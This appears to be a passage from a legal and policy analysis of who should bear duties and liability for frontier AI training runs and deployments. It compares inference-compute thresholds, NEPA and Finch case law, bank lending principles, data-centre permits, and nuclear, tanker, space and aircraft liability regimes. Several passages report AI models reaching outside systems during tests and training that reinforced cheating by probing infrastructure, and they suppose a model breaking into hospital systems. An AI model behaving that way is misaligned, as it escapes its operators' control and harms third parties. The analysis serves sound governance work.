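Responsibility is harder to assign when a contractor runs the test. Models that companies tested through the contractor Irregular also reached outside systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described the incidents involving Irregular as separate from its own. Suppose a developer runs an unreleased model on its own servers while a contractor sets the tasks and connects the model to a test network. The contractor can close the network and the developer can cut off the model, so each could claim that the other was the deployer. A drafter can avoid this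 dispute by making the developer responsible for monitoring any unreleased model, wherever the test takes place, and the contractor responsible for isolating the network it provides. Both duties are needed because the developer may not notice a badly configured network and the contractor may not be able to see the model's reasoning.

For internal use, the duties should start when the developer first lets a model run programs or use a network. If they started at release, they would never have applied to OpenAI's research model.

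### Whether inference compute should trigger a duty

Ansari reviews three regimes built on training thresholds (the AI Act, Biden's revoked order and a non-statutory UK code) and finds that none attaches a duty to inference compute. Ansari also says that none of them covers inference, which is true of their thresholds but not of the AI Act as a whole, since everything the recruitment agency must do under Article 26 concerns inference.

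The argument for adding a duty is that a developer can keep training compute below the threshold and then spend more compute on each answer. A deployer can also spend more compute on each answer when it runs someone else's model. Measuring this compute would be fairly cheap. Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that companies already sell or use the basic technology for 15 of them. All four vendors in the survey count the tokens each request uses, because they charge for them.

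However, it is hard to find a threshold that separates dangerous use from ordinary use. The usual estimate for inference is two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. The table applies this estimate to three invented users.

| User | Tokens | Total inference compute | Compute for the largest single task |
|---|---|---|---|
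| Chatbot with 100 million daily users, for one year | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Mathematicians searching for one proof | 10¹¹ | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 7.4 × 10²¹ |
| Criminals running 1,000 hacking agents | 10¹¹ | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Total compute mostly reflects how popular a service is. The chatbot uses about 1,800 times as much as the criminals, so any threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a huge number of harmless services. A threshold on the compute used for a single task would better exclude the chatbot, but it would cover the mathematicians long before the criminals, because the criminals have divided their work among 1,000 agents.

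A per-task compute threshold might have flagged some of the agents in the July incident, since OpenAI reports that the agents behind most of the activity used an extremely large amount of reasoning. It would also have flagged other difficult tests that went as planned. Each agent's compute would have understated what the group could do, because the agents pooled results from runs that OpenAI had set up as separate tasks.

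The 12 million TPP limit on rented chips already covers most inference, because it counts capacity almost regardless of its use. But it measures danger no better than a token count does. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the chatbot needs about 1,070 H100s, which is over the limit. The criminals could stay under it with 100 H100s and finish in just over two days, for about $10,000.

A fixed inference threshold would also become less useful over time, as training thresholds do. Ansari notes that the training compute needed for a given ability falls roughly threefold each year on the most demanding benchmarks, and expects the compute signature of highly capable inference to shrink too.

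Enforcement depends heavily on the deployer's cooperation. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 methods as adequate against a user with few resources, but none as adequate against a state-level deployer that hosts the model itself. A second person checked only seven of the technical readiness ratings, and nobody else checked the adequacy ratings. The main conclusion is still hard to dispute, because a firm that runs a model on its own machines can switch off the filters and the token counter.

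Monitoring inference also raises privacy problems. A report on a training run reveals information about one company, whereas a record of inference may reveal what a patient asked a hospital's chatbot. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications. A regulator could intrude less by collecting only token totals for each business customer, but it couldn't tell from those totals whether a request came from a pharmacist or a poisoner.

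Inference compute is more useful as a record than as a trigger for deployers' duties. Vendors could keep token totals for large customers and give them to a regulator that is investigating an incident. The duties could instead depend on what the deployer allows the model to do. For example, the law could cover any organisation that lets a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations run programs or act on outside systems without a person approving each step. Many harmless coding assistants would meet that test, so the duties would have to be light: reliable logs, a named person who can stop the agent, and prompt reports of serious incidents. The test would also miss dangerous models below the training threshold.

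### Which harms a deployer can prevent

A deployer is best placed to prevent harms that come from its own choice of users, tasks and permissions. A hospital, for example, can stop a visitor from using a system meant for pharmacists, and can require a doctor to check a dose before anyone acts on it. The developer can't do either from a distance. The hospital is also likely to hear about a harmful mistake first, so it is in a good position to report incidents and withdraw the service.

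A deployer can do much less about a dangerous ability or tendency that the model acquired in training. OpenAI found that training reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems, and that these attempts became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident. A hospital would be very unlikely to discover such a tendency by trying the model on letters for a few weeks. The developer can test for it, change the training or decide not to release the model. The developer also determines how well it protects the weights before release, and a deployer can't undo an earlier theft.

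But a deployer's settings can make a trained tendency less dangerous. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it used ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of difficult tasks and these measures reduce that to 0.05%. A business that runs 100,000 such tasks a month would still have about 50 incidents, so it would also need monitoring and a way to stop the agents.

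The firm that hosts an open-weight model has to provide all of this itself. A large company could do so, and the law can reasonably hold it to much the same standard as a developer that runs its own model. A firm with eight rented chips probably has neither the staff to test for hidden tendencies nor the money to pay for a serious accident. For such firms, the last chance for a party that understands the model to prevent the harm is when the developer decides whether to publish the weights.

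## What infrastructure approval shows

A cloud provider that rents out 50,000 chips and an investor that pays for them both support a project that somebody else runs. Public agencies have been in a similar position for decades, because they approve and subsidise railways, oil wells and pipelines that private companies build. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of certain projects before building, funding or approving them. Agencies, developers and campaigners have fought in court ever since over how far beyond the project itself those studies must extend.

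NEPA requires an agency to check and report a project's environmental effects, but it doesn't require the agency to refuse any project. The agency has to publish an environmental impact statement, which describes the project's significant effects and the feasible alternatives. It can then approve the project even if the statement describes it as very harmful.

### When public money or a permit counts

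An agency needs to write the statement only for a "major Federal action". This term used to be broad. In 2003, the regulations included actions with major effects that were "potentially subject to Federal control and responsibility".

Congress narrowed the term in June 2023. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code now requires the agency to determine that the action is subject to "substantial" federal control and responsibility. The definition excludes private projects with little or no federal funding, and projects in which an agency has little involvement and can't control the outcome. It also excludes loans, loan guarantees and other financial help if the agency "does not exercise sufficient control and responsibility" over how the recipient uses the money or over the action's effects.

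The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) already had a very similar exclusion for loans, with loan guarantees for farms and small businesses as examples. The reason is probably practical. If an agency guarantees a farmer's loan but has no say in what the farmer plants, a long study of the crop's effects would cost money without affecting what gets planted.

The words "does not exercise" weaken the rule, though, because an agency that attaches no conditions to its money has fewer duties than one that supervises the project. Congress can order an agency to attach conditions, but a private investor under the same rule could avoid duties by giving up its board seat and no longer asking questions. A compute rule for funders should therefore depend on the control that a funder could reasonably have obtained, for example by leading the investment round.

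A funder's share of the cost is also a poor measure of its control. President Trump's July 2025 order on data-centre permits presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't amount to substantial federal control. A $7 billion federal loan towards the $15 billion Abilene venture would fall under that presumption, even though a lender could attach almost any condition to a loan that large.

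A practical ability to block a project may not be enough either. In *Ringsred v. Duluth* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a city parking ramp was not a federal action, even though the Secretary of the Interior had a "factual veto" over it. Crusoe is in a similar position at Abilene, where it could stop a training run by cutting the power but may have no legal right to do so.

### Effects an agency has no power to prevent

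The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) is the main case on approvers with limited powers. Congress stopped granting new operating permits to Mexican trucking companies in 1982, and in 2001 the President announced he would lift the ban. Congress then barred the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration from processing applications until it issued certain safety rules, so no Mexican truck could enter the U.S. interior until the agency acted. The agency studied the pollution from its own roadside inspections but left out the exhaust from the trucks that would arrive once the rules were in place.

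All nine justices accepted this. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the agency had to register any company that was willing and able to meet the safety and financial requirements. It couldn't reject one for polluting, and it couldn't overrule the President. The trucks would not have come without the agency's rules, but the court held that "but for" causation isn't enough to make an agency the legal cause of an effect it has no power to prevent.

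The challengers also argued that a full study would inform the public even if the agency couldn't act on it. The court rejected this because NEPA's main purpose is to improve the agency's own decisions.

The Clean Air Act part of the case used a different test. An agency had to count later emissions if it both could practicably control them and would keep that control through a continuing programme. The trucking agency didn't meet this test either, because after registering a company, it couldn't choose the trucks' routes or even know whether the company would send any.

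The two tests can give different results for a funder. An investor that pays for a whole training run in advance can refuse at the start but has very little power afterwards, while one that pays monthly keeps its power for as long as the developer needs the next payment.

### A railway and the oil it would carry

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah, meant mainly to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin towards refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, wrote an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices. The Board estimated that emissions from the extra oil could equal 0.04% to 0.1% of the world's total, but it didn't fully analyse the effects of more drilling at one end of the line and more refining at the other.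 An appeals court cancelled the approval partly for this reason.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none, though the justices differed in their reasons. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that courts must give agencies broad freedom to decide what a study covers. Under NEPA, the agency doesn't have to study a separate project, such as an oil well, even if the railway makes it foreseeable. It does have to consider the railway's own effects when they appear far away, such as run-off from the line that harms fish many miles down a river.

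Kavanaugh added that the Board had no authority over wells or refineries. Railways are also common carriers, which must carry any cargo on reasonable request, so the Board couldn't have approved the line on the condition that it carry no oil.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for three justices, relied only on the limits of the Board's authority. In her view, the Board had no duty to study what other companies would do with the oil, because it couldn't lawfully reject the railway on that basis. On this reasoning, an agency with more power to prevent harm has a wider duty to look for it.

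The difference would matter if Congress let the Board refuse railways on climate grounds. The Board would probably then have to study the oil's effects under Sotomayor's reasoning, while under Kavanaugh's it might still be able to treat the wells as separate projects. A cloud provider already has a similar power to refuse, because it can usually turn a customer away for any lawful reason, so Sotomayor's test would give it much wider duties than Kavanaugh's.

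The limits of an approver's power aren't always obvious. Board member Oberman dissented from the approval because he thought the Board could refuse a railway whose entire purpose was to increase oil production. A compute statute can avoid this dispute by listing the grounds on which a provider may or must refuse service.

Kavanaugh also wrote that a flaw in the study doesn't necessarily cancel the approval, unless the agency might have decided differently without the flaw. The same rule would be sensible for compute. If a provider forgets to check a customer that would have passed easily, the regulator could fine the provider and let the training run continue.

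### Burning the oil from a well

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024) tends to support the opposite conclusion. A developer wanted to produce oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey for 20 years. Like NEPA, the British law required an environmental assessment but let the council approve a harmful project. The council first told the developer to include the emissions from burning the oil, but later accepted an assessment limited to emissions at the site.

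The court ruled by three votes to two that the council had acted unlawfully. Both sides agreed that customers would inevitably burn the oil, and the council could estimate the resulting emissions. According to Solicitors Journal's *Making sense of the decision in Finch*, Lord Leggatt, who wrote for the majority, regarded extraction as necessary and sufficient for the emissions, even though a refinery would process the oil first.

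The majority contrasted oil with steel. A steelworks may supply parts for cars and aircraft, but steel has so many uses that a council could reasonably conclude that nobody can estimate the emissions from all of them. In its note *Climate change must be counted*, the barristers' chambers 4-5 Gray's Inn Square expects a sizeable grey area between the two, including transport schemes and large housing estates.

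The court also rejected the idea that an approver can ignore an effect because another authority regulates it, as Leigh Day's memo *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council & others* shows. Leigh Day acted for the claimant and naturally emphasises the parts that helped its client. The memo also quotes Lord Leggatt's answer to the argument that the emissions were outside the developer's control: "if no oil is extracted, no combustion emissions will occur".

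Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that national governments should deal with emissions from burning oil. He considered it constitutionally inappropriate for a local council to make decisions based on its own views about those emissions.

*Finch* and the American cases are compatible because they interpret different laws with different purposes. The American justices asked what information would help the agency decide. The UK Supreme Court also wanted the assessment to inform public debate about the project's environmental harm, which it can do even if the council would have approved the wells anyway. A drafter should therefore decide first who will use the information. If a cloud provider has to check a training run only to decide whether to accept it, the provider's power to refuse is a natural limit on that duty. If it has to report the run so that a regulator can act, it doesn't matter whether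 it could have refused.

*Finch* also addresses the common objection that someone else would do it anyway. Lord Leggatt cited a United Nations report estimating that each barrel of oil left undeveloped in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels over the longer term, because other producers replace only part of the lost supply. Replacement may also be partial when a cloud provider refuses a customer, although nobody has a comparable estimate for compute. The customer may find other chips, and the provider will probably rent the chips it didn't rent to them to somebody else.

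### What banks require under the Equator Principles

Private banks have written similar rules for themselves. In 2003, ten banks launched the Equator Principles, voluntary standards based on those of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment. They apply mainly to project finance for projects costing at least $10 million, where the project's own income repays the loan.

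A bank that follows the principles sorts each project into one of three categories by its likely environmental and social harm. For a high-risk project, the borrower must assess the harm, consult the people affected, plan how to reduce it and give them a way to complain. An independent expert reviews this work. The borrower also promises in the loan contract to carry out its plan, and an independent monitor checks that it does so during the life of the loan. If the borrower breaks the promise, the bank first tries to get it to comply and can then use its remedies under the contract.

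There is some evidence about which banks adopt the Equator Principles, but much less about whether the projects they finance cause less harm. *Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) compared banks that had adopted the principles with banks that hadn't. Adopters were larger and had stronger social and environmental policies. However, banks with strong policies may have been more willing to sign, and a bank's policies may not reflect what happens at the dams or mines it finances. Testing whether the principles reduce harm would require comparing similar projects with and without loans made under them, which is hard because banks publish little about individual borrowers.

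The Dakota Access oil pipeline shows how a lender can lose its influence once it has paid out the loan. Most of the banks that financed the pipeline had adopted the principles, yet the project drew large protests led by the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe. In 2017 ING, BNP Paribas and DNB sold their shares of the loan. The pipeline still opened a few months later, because the developer already had the money and the sales only changed whom it had to repay.

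Voluntary rules also let banks leave. JPMorgan, which arranged the construction loans at Abilene, withdrew from the principles in 2024, as did three other large American banks. A bank that stayed would still have looked mainly at the campus's effects on its surroundings, such as noise, water use and air pollution. A version of the principles for compute could work the same way, with the borrower promising that its tenants will report large training runs. But it would need to be law to bind banks that find it inconvenient to require that promise.

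### The rules applied to a training run

Suppose the developer from the earlier example rents 50,000 H100 chips for 180 days at a cost of $432 million, and an investor supplies $300 million in monthly instalments specifically for that run. None of the rules below applies to these companies directly, so the table shows what a similar rule would require.

| Rule | Cloud provider approving the run | Investor funding the run |
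|---|---|---|
| NEPA's exclusion for loans | Has a duty; it controls the chips throughout | Has a duty, because it can withhold the next instalment; ordinary shareholders probably don't |
| *Public Citizen* | Considers any harm it could prevent by refusing or suspending service | The same, through withholding money |
| *Seven County*, majority | Considers the run, but not what deployers later do with the model | The same; also ignores the developer's other projects |
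| *Seven County*, Sotomayor | Also considers later uses, if it may refuse because of them | The same |
| *Finch* | Considers later effects that are near certain and possible to estimate | The same |
| Equator Principles | No direct equivalent | Obtains an assessment and promises, then monitors until repayment |

*Finch* is the hardest to apply. If the developer completes the run, a model will almost certainly exist, and the provider can estimate how much compute went into it. But it is uncertain whether someone will use the model for a cyberattack, and the model will also have thousands of harmless uses. In that respect, the model is more like steel than oil. A rule based on *Finch* would justify requiring the provider to report the size of the run, but not requiring it to predict every crime a customer might commit with the finished model.

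*Public Citizen* has a loophole when the approver is a private company. A cloud provider's power to suspend a customer comes largely from a contract that it helps to write. If its duties depended on that power, it could promise never to suspend the customer and then claim that it couldn't have prevented the harm. An agency can't give up its powers to avoid work in this way, because they come from Congress. A statute should make a provider's promises not to suspend customers unenforceable when a regulator orders a suspension.

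### Where the comparison fails

Courts defer to agencies partly because agencies have expertise and are answerable for how they use it. The Surface Transportation Board had to give reasons for approving the railway. It held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments, and opponents could challenge the approval in court. A cloud provider has none of these duties when it accepts a customer, and it may own a quarter of that customer. A regulator shouldn't defer to the provider's judgement as courts defer to the Board's under *Seven County*.

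Copying the agency's procedures wouldn't solve this. A developer can't describe its training plans at a public meeting without helping its competitors, and it would be strange for Google to publish its reasons for rejecting Anthropic. A confidential report to a regulator is a better substitute for public comment, although outsiders then have to trust the regulator.

The other difference is how quickly a facility's use can change. The wells at Horse Hill would have produced oil for 20 years, but a rented cluster can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model in a day. The 2023 amendments normally give an agency up to two years to complete an environmental impact statement, about four times as long as the 180-day run in the example.

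A single approval at the start therefore suits buildings much better than training runs. The cloud provider needs to keep measuring the customer's use, and the regulator needs a quick way to act if that use changes. The Clean Air Act's test of continuing control is a better starting point for a compute rule than NEPA's single study.

### Permits and pauses as limits on compute

A government can limit compute more directly by refusing permits for data centres or connections to the electricity grid. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, and an authority can do so without any law on AI. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, and state legislators, including some in New York, proposed their own pauses in 2026.

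These measures restrict how much new computing power companies can connect, but they do little about any particular model because existing chips keep running. The 32,000 H100s that could complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days are about 0.16% of the AI computing power that existed at the end of 2025. A pause would also make existing chips more expensive. Developers of the largest models can probably outbid universities and small companies for them, so the training that worries people most might be the last to stop.

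A developer refused a grid connection in Texas can try another state or country, or generate its own electricity from gas if local rules allow it. A national moratorium would close off more of these options, but it would also delay data centres for hospitals and banks unless it defined "AI data centre" precisely enough to exclude them. Such a definition may be hard to apply, because an owner seeking a permit may not yet know what its tenants will run.

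Electricity is also an imprecise measure of compute. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, places special duties on new grid users that need about 75 megawatts or more, including being ready to disconnect in an emergency. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the 50,000 chips in the example would use 70 megawatts, just below that threshold, while performing 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so each year larger training runs can stay below a fixed megawatt threshold.

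The equipment that lets a grid operator disconnect a data centre in an emergency could also be useful to an AI regulator. Texas requires it to prevent blackouts, and using it to stop a dangerous model would need separate legal authority. Disconnecting a data centre would also interrupt service for every customer using it, not only the one running the model.

### Whether a site permit can govern later training

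A permit binds the company that holds it, which may have no role in training. At Abilene, the owner of the buildings leases them to a tenant, which provides cloud services to OpenAI. A planning authority could require the owner's lease to make the tenant include a clause in its cloud contract that obliges OpenAI to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations. If OpenAI broke the clause, however, the authority would have to penalise the owner for something the owner couldn't see.

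The authority also needs the legal power to consider the model. American zoning law generally regulates how owners use land, such as whether a site is a factory or a shop, much more than who the tenant is. A county that refused a permit because it objected to the models to be trained there would probably face the same argument as the railway board, that it had exceeded its powers. Lord Sales's concern also applies, because county planners are a poor choice to decide how much AI the whole country should train.

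A government that owns the land has more freedom, because it can set terms as a landlord. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure called for leasing federal sites for data centres and requiring companies that develop or run models there to cooperate with government evaluations of those models. President Trump revoked the order that July. A developer that objects to such terms can build on private land instead.

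Permits are better suited to requirements for the building itself, such as guards, electricity meters, records of how many chips it holds and access for inspectors. The owner controls most of these, and an inspector can check them without understanding the models. The duty to report a training run should stay with the developer, wherever it rents its chips.

The permit should also expire. Under the Clean Air Act, large sources of pollution need operating permits that last no more than five years and require monitoring and regular certification of compliance. A data centre could have a similar permit, which would also require its operator to tell the regulator between renewals if it adds many chips or connects its machines to another site. The regulator should be able to impose daily fines for missing records, because it is unlikely to respond to a minor violation by closing a data centre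 that thousands of customers depend on.

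## What liability law for reactors, ships, rockets and aircraft shows

A permit can make an accident less likely, but somebody still has to compensate the victims when one does happen. Lawmakers have already decided who pays when a reactor leaks, a tanker breaks up, a satellite falls on a farm or an aircraft crashes. Each of these activities involves an operator, suppliers, customers and investors or lenders, much as a large training run does.

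### Reactors: the operator pays for everyone

The Paris Convention of 1960 governs liability for nuclear accidents in much of western Europe. It directs all liability for an accident to the reactor's operator, a rule known as channelling. The operator is strictly liable, and victims can't sue anybody else. The current text, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2024), includes changes that took effect in 2022. Countries must now normally make the operator liable for at least €700 million, and the operator must have insurance or other financial security to cover its liability.

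The official commentary, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), gives two main reasons for channelling liability to the operator. First, insurers will risk only a limited amount on a single reactor. Suppose they will risk €1 billion, and the operator and nine suppliers each buy €100 million of cover. Victims who can prove only that a pump was defective may get no more than the pump maker's €100 million. If the operator buys all the cover, victims can claim the full €1 billion. Second, channelling is meant to avoid years of lawsuits over which company caused the accident.

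Victims also need to know who the operator is. The public authority designates the operator, usually when granting the licence, and courts must accept that choice. A similar rule would settle whether Crusoe or Oracle is the operator at Abilene.

The common criticism of channelling is that suppliers escape the consequences of their mistakes. The commentary accepts that victims could often sue the maker of a defective part under ordinary law. The convention also stops the operator from recovering its money from suppliers, unless they agreed to this in a contract. The operator can also recover from an individual who meant to cause the damage, but not from that person's employer.

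Japan has a similar rule. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, thousands of people brought a claim against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors, but a Tokyo court rejected it in 2016. The operator, TEPCO, had unlimited liability but had to hold only ¥120 billion in financial security for the site. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, and TEPCO could pay it only with government support.

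India tried to make suppliers share the cost through a 2010 liability law that let an operator recover compensation from a supplier of defective equipment. No American company has built a reactor there since, and in December 2025 India replaced the law with one that drops this right. Other obstacles, including price, also kept American companies away, so the law may not have been the main cause.

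The right to recover by contract only partly answers the criticism. An electric utility buying a reactor may have enough bargaining power to make the supplier accept some of the risk, but a start-up renting chips from Google probably doesn't.

The convention covers only risks that ordinary liability law handles badly. For example, it excludes finished radioisotopes used in medicine and industry because ordinary insurance already covers them. An AI law could likewise channel liability for attacks on a power grid by an AI model and leave claims over wrong credit scores to the ordinary courts.

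### Tankers: the shipowner pays first, then the oil buyers

The oil tanker treaties divide the cost of pollution between the ship's owner and companies that receive oil. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the registered owner is strictly liable but can normally limit its liability to an amount based on the ship's size. If the ship carries more than 2,000 tons of oil, the owner must insure up to that limit, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) sets out the treaties in full.

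Victims can't normally sue the crew, the ship's manager or the charterer (the company that hires the ship) unless that party meant to cause the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that it would probably happen. Unlike a reactor operator, the shipowner keeps any right to recover its payment from whoever was at fault.

A separate fund pays victims when the shipowner's money isn't enough. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year has to contribute. According to the treaty's preamble, this is because the shipping industry shouldn't bear the whole cost of moving oil for others.

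Suppose a tanker of 100,000 gross tonnage causes damage worth 300 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth roughly $1.40 in 2025:

- The shipowner's insurer pays the first 64.5 million SDR.
- The main fund pays the next 138.5 million, which brings the total to its ceiling of 203 million.
- A supplementary fund pays the last 97 million if the country has joined it. Otherwise, each victim receives about 68% of what they are owed.

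By 2025 the funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents, paid about $1 billion and gained more than 120 member states. IOPC Funds is judging its own work when it calls the system highly successful, but the payments show that an international body can collect money from an industry's customers for decades.

A similar fund for AI could charge companies for the compute they buy. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, a year's use of the five leading developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents costs about $107 billion, so a 0.5% charge would raise more than $500 million a year. Cloud providers' billing records would make the charge easy to calculate for customers that rent compute. The fund would also need the tanker treaty's rule that counts subsidiaries and sister companies together. Otherwise, a buyer could stay below the threshold by dividing its purchases among them.

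The drawback is that contributions depend only on how much oil a company receives, so a company that hires well-maintained tankers pays as much per tonne as one that hires poorly maintained ones.

A charterer can also lose its protection. In 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany while carrying oil for Total. France's highest court decided in 2012 that Total had been reckless in vetting the ship, a check it carried out voluntarily, and had therefore lost any protection it had as a charterer. The ruling may lead some companies to vet ships more carefully and others not to vet them at all.

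### Rockets: everyone who took part is liable

The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971) makes countries pay for damage, even though private companies now carry out many launches. A country is a "launching State" if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (Pedrazzi, 2008) explains that a single launch can therefore have four or more launching States.

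Suppose the Norwegian government pays France to launch a satellite on a French rocket from a base that Brazil provides, and falling debris causes $900 million of damage in Peru. France, Norway and Brazil are jointly and severally liable, which means that Peru can demand the full amount from any one of them.

*A new look at the "launching State"* (Schrogl and Davies, 2002), by two officials who ran a United Nations working group on the subject, explains the rule as extra protection for victims. The rule may seem unfair to Brazil, which had little control over the rocket, but the launch site is often the easiest fact to establish. A private launch company also has less freedom to choose a site than to choose where to register, so it can't easily avoid the rule by setting up in a country with weak laws.

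Sea Launch, a venture of companies from the United States, Russia, Ukraine and Norway, showed the weakness of relying on territory to assign liability. It launched rockets from a converted oil platform on the high seas, outside any country's territory. A compute law based on territory could have the same problem with a training run spread across several countries.

The word "procures" is unclear too. It covers a government that buys a launch, but it is harder to say when a private company's purchase of a launch makes its government liable. In 2024, Ishiyama and Kobata of Japan's space agency were still trying to define the word in *Toward the Clarification of the Concept of "State Which Procures the Launching"*. A court would have similar trouble deciding whether a bank that orders a model has "initiated" its training under California's SB 53.

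The launching states can agree among themselves how to divide the bill. Schrogl and Davies report that China's agreements limit its share to accidents before the payload reaches its proper orbit. Peru isn't bound by any such agreement, so Brazil bears the loss if it pays the $900 million and France refuses to reimburse it. When two countries' space objects collide and harm a third country, the convention divides the cost by fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault.

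A launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault, but it pays for damage to another country's satellite only if it was at fault. The difference is reasonable because people on the ground didn't choose to take part in a dangerous activity. A hospital attacked by an escaped AI agent is much like the people on the ground, while another developer taking part in the same test is more like the satellite's owner.

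These rules have rarely been tested. According to Pedrazzi, only one international claim had been made under the convention up to 2008. It arose after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive fragments over northern Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about C$6 million and accepted roughly half, and the Soviet Union never admitted liability under the convention.

The United States adds its own rules for companies. The U.S. Code (2010) requires a licensed launch company to buy insurance that also protects its contractors, its customers and the government. Federal regulations (eCFR) also require the participants to waive claims against each other. For claims above the required insurance, the government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. These rules avoid much of the duplicate insurance that channelling is meant to prevent, while still letting victims sue a careless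 supplier.

### Aircraft: owners who hand over the plane

Banks and leasing companies own many of the aircraft that airlines fly. Some American states have laws that can make an aircraft's owner pay for a pilot's mistakes, and Holland & Knight (2025) warns that victims may choose to sue in those states. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 44112, limits this liability. Under its current wording, an owner, lessor or secured lender can be liable only if it has "actual possession or operational control" of the aircraft (FindLaw, *Limitation of liability*). The U.S. Code (2020) defines a lessor as somebody who leases out an aircraft for at least 30 days, so a company that rents out planes for shorter periods doesn't meet that definition.

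Congress strengthened the protection in 2018. As Fitzpatrick & Hunt's *Immunity from liability for aircraft lessors* shows, the older text covered injury and damage "on land or water". Florida's Supreme Court decided in 2011 that this didn't include passengers on board. Congress removed the phrase "on land or water". It also replaced "control" with "operational control", which makes it harder to argue that a lessor controls a plane merely because it could cancel the lease. But AOPA's *For the record out of your control*, written for aircraft owners, warns that some courts may still read the law narrowly.

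A bank that lends against a data centre is in a similar position to an aircraft lender. But a cloud provider, unlike an aircraft lessor, keeps the chips in its own building, maintains them and can switch them off. It has possession and at least some operational control, so a rule copied from this statute would probably not protect it.

### Contaminated land: lenders who might have interfered

Lenders had much more trouble with the 1980 US Superfund law, which makes owners and operators of polluted sites pay for the cleanup. The law exempted a lender that held ownership rights mainly to secure its loan, "without participating in the management" of the site, but didn't define participation.

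Fleet Factors had lent money to a cloth-printing company in Georgia that went bankrupt. In 1982 Fleet hired a contractor to auction the company's equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and a large quantity of asbestos at the plant, spent nearly $400,000 on the cleanup, and sued Fleet. In 1990 a federal appeals court said a lender could be liable even if it had made no decisions about hazardous waste, as long as its part in the company's financial management showed a *capacity* to influence how the company treated that waste.

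That frightened lenders, since almost any bank can influence a borrower that needs its money. In a 1991 survey by the American Bankers Association, about 62% of the community banks that replied had rejected loan applications because of possible environmental liability, and about 46% had stopped lending to certain kinds of business. The association wanted Congress to change the law, so it had a reason to publicise bad news. The survey also doesn't show whether the rejected borrowers were dangerous. But its results are consistent with the earlier example of the cloud provider that refuses all ten small customers.

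Lenders also began to investigate more, and many required a survey of a site's history before lending. In 1993 the standards organisation ASTM published a common method for these surveys, which let a buyer or lender check a site fairly cheaply. There is no equivalent survey for a training run, so lenders exposed to liability for AI accidents would probably refuse more loans and investigate less than these lenders did.

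The EPA tried to protect lenders with a regulation in 1992, but a court struck it down two years later. Congress amended the statute in 1996. A lender now counts as participating in management only if it actually takes part, for example by taking over decisions about environmental compliance. An unused power to influence the borrower doesn't count. The lender may inspect the site, require a clean-up as a condition of the loan, and even seize the property, provided it tries to sell it at the earliest reasonable opportunity.

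The list of permitted acts is the most useful part for a compute rule. Without it, any safety condition in a loan could count as evidence of influence. An AI law could state that a funder doesn't become liable merely by requiring safety tests, reading the results or stopping its payments.

### One AI accident under five laws

Suppose a developer with $200 million in assets rents 50,000 chips from a very rich cloud provider. An equally rich investor owns 30% of the developer and has one seat on its board. The developer carelessly leaves a test network open, and its unreleased model breaks into hospital systems and causes $1 billion in damage. The cloud provider and the investor did nothing wrong.

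None of the five laws covers this accident, so the table applies their rules by analogy. Any compulsory insurance and the matching limit on liability are both assumed to be $500 million. The table shows who bears the cost after the developer has reimbursed the cloud provider as far as it can, where the law allows.

| Law | Developer | Cloud provider | Main investor | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
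| Reactors, with the developer as operator | $500 million, through its insurer | Nothing | Nothing | $500 million, from the government or left unpaid |
| Tankers, with the cloud provider as shipowner | $200 million | $300 million, through its insurer | Nothing | $500 million, from a fund paid for by large buyers of compute |
| Rockets | $200 million | $800 million | Nothing, unless it "procured" the run | Nothing |
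| Aircraft | $200 million | Up to $800 million, if another law makes owners liable | Nothing | Victims lose whatever the cloud provider doesn't owe |
| Contaminated land | $200 million | $800 million | Nothing | Nothing |

In the tanker row, the cloud provider counts as the shipowner because it owns the machines and the developer rents them. A legislature could decide that the developer is more like the shipowner. The developer's insurer would then pay the first $500 million, and the cloud provider would probably pay nothing.

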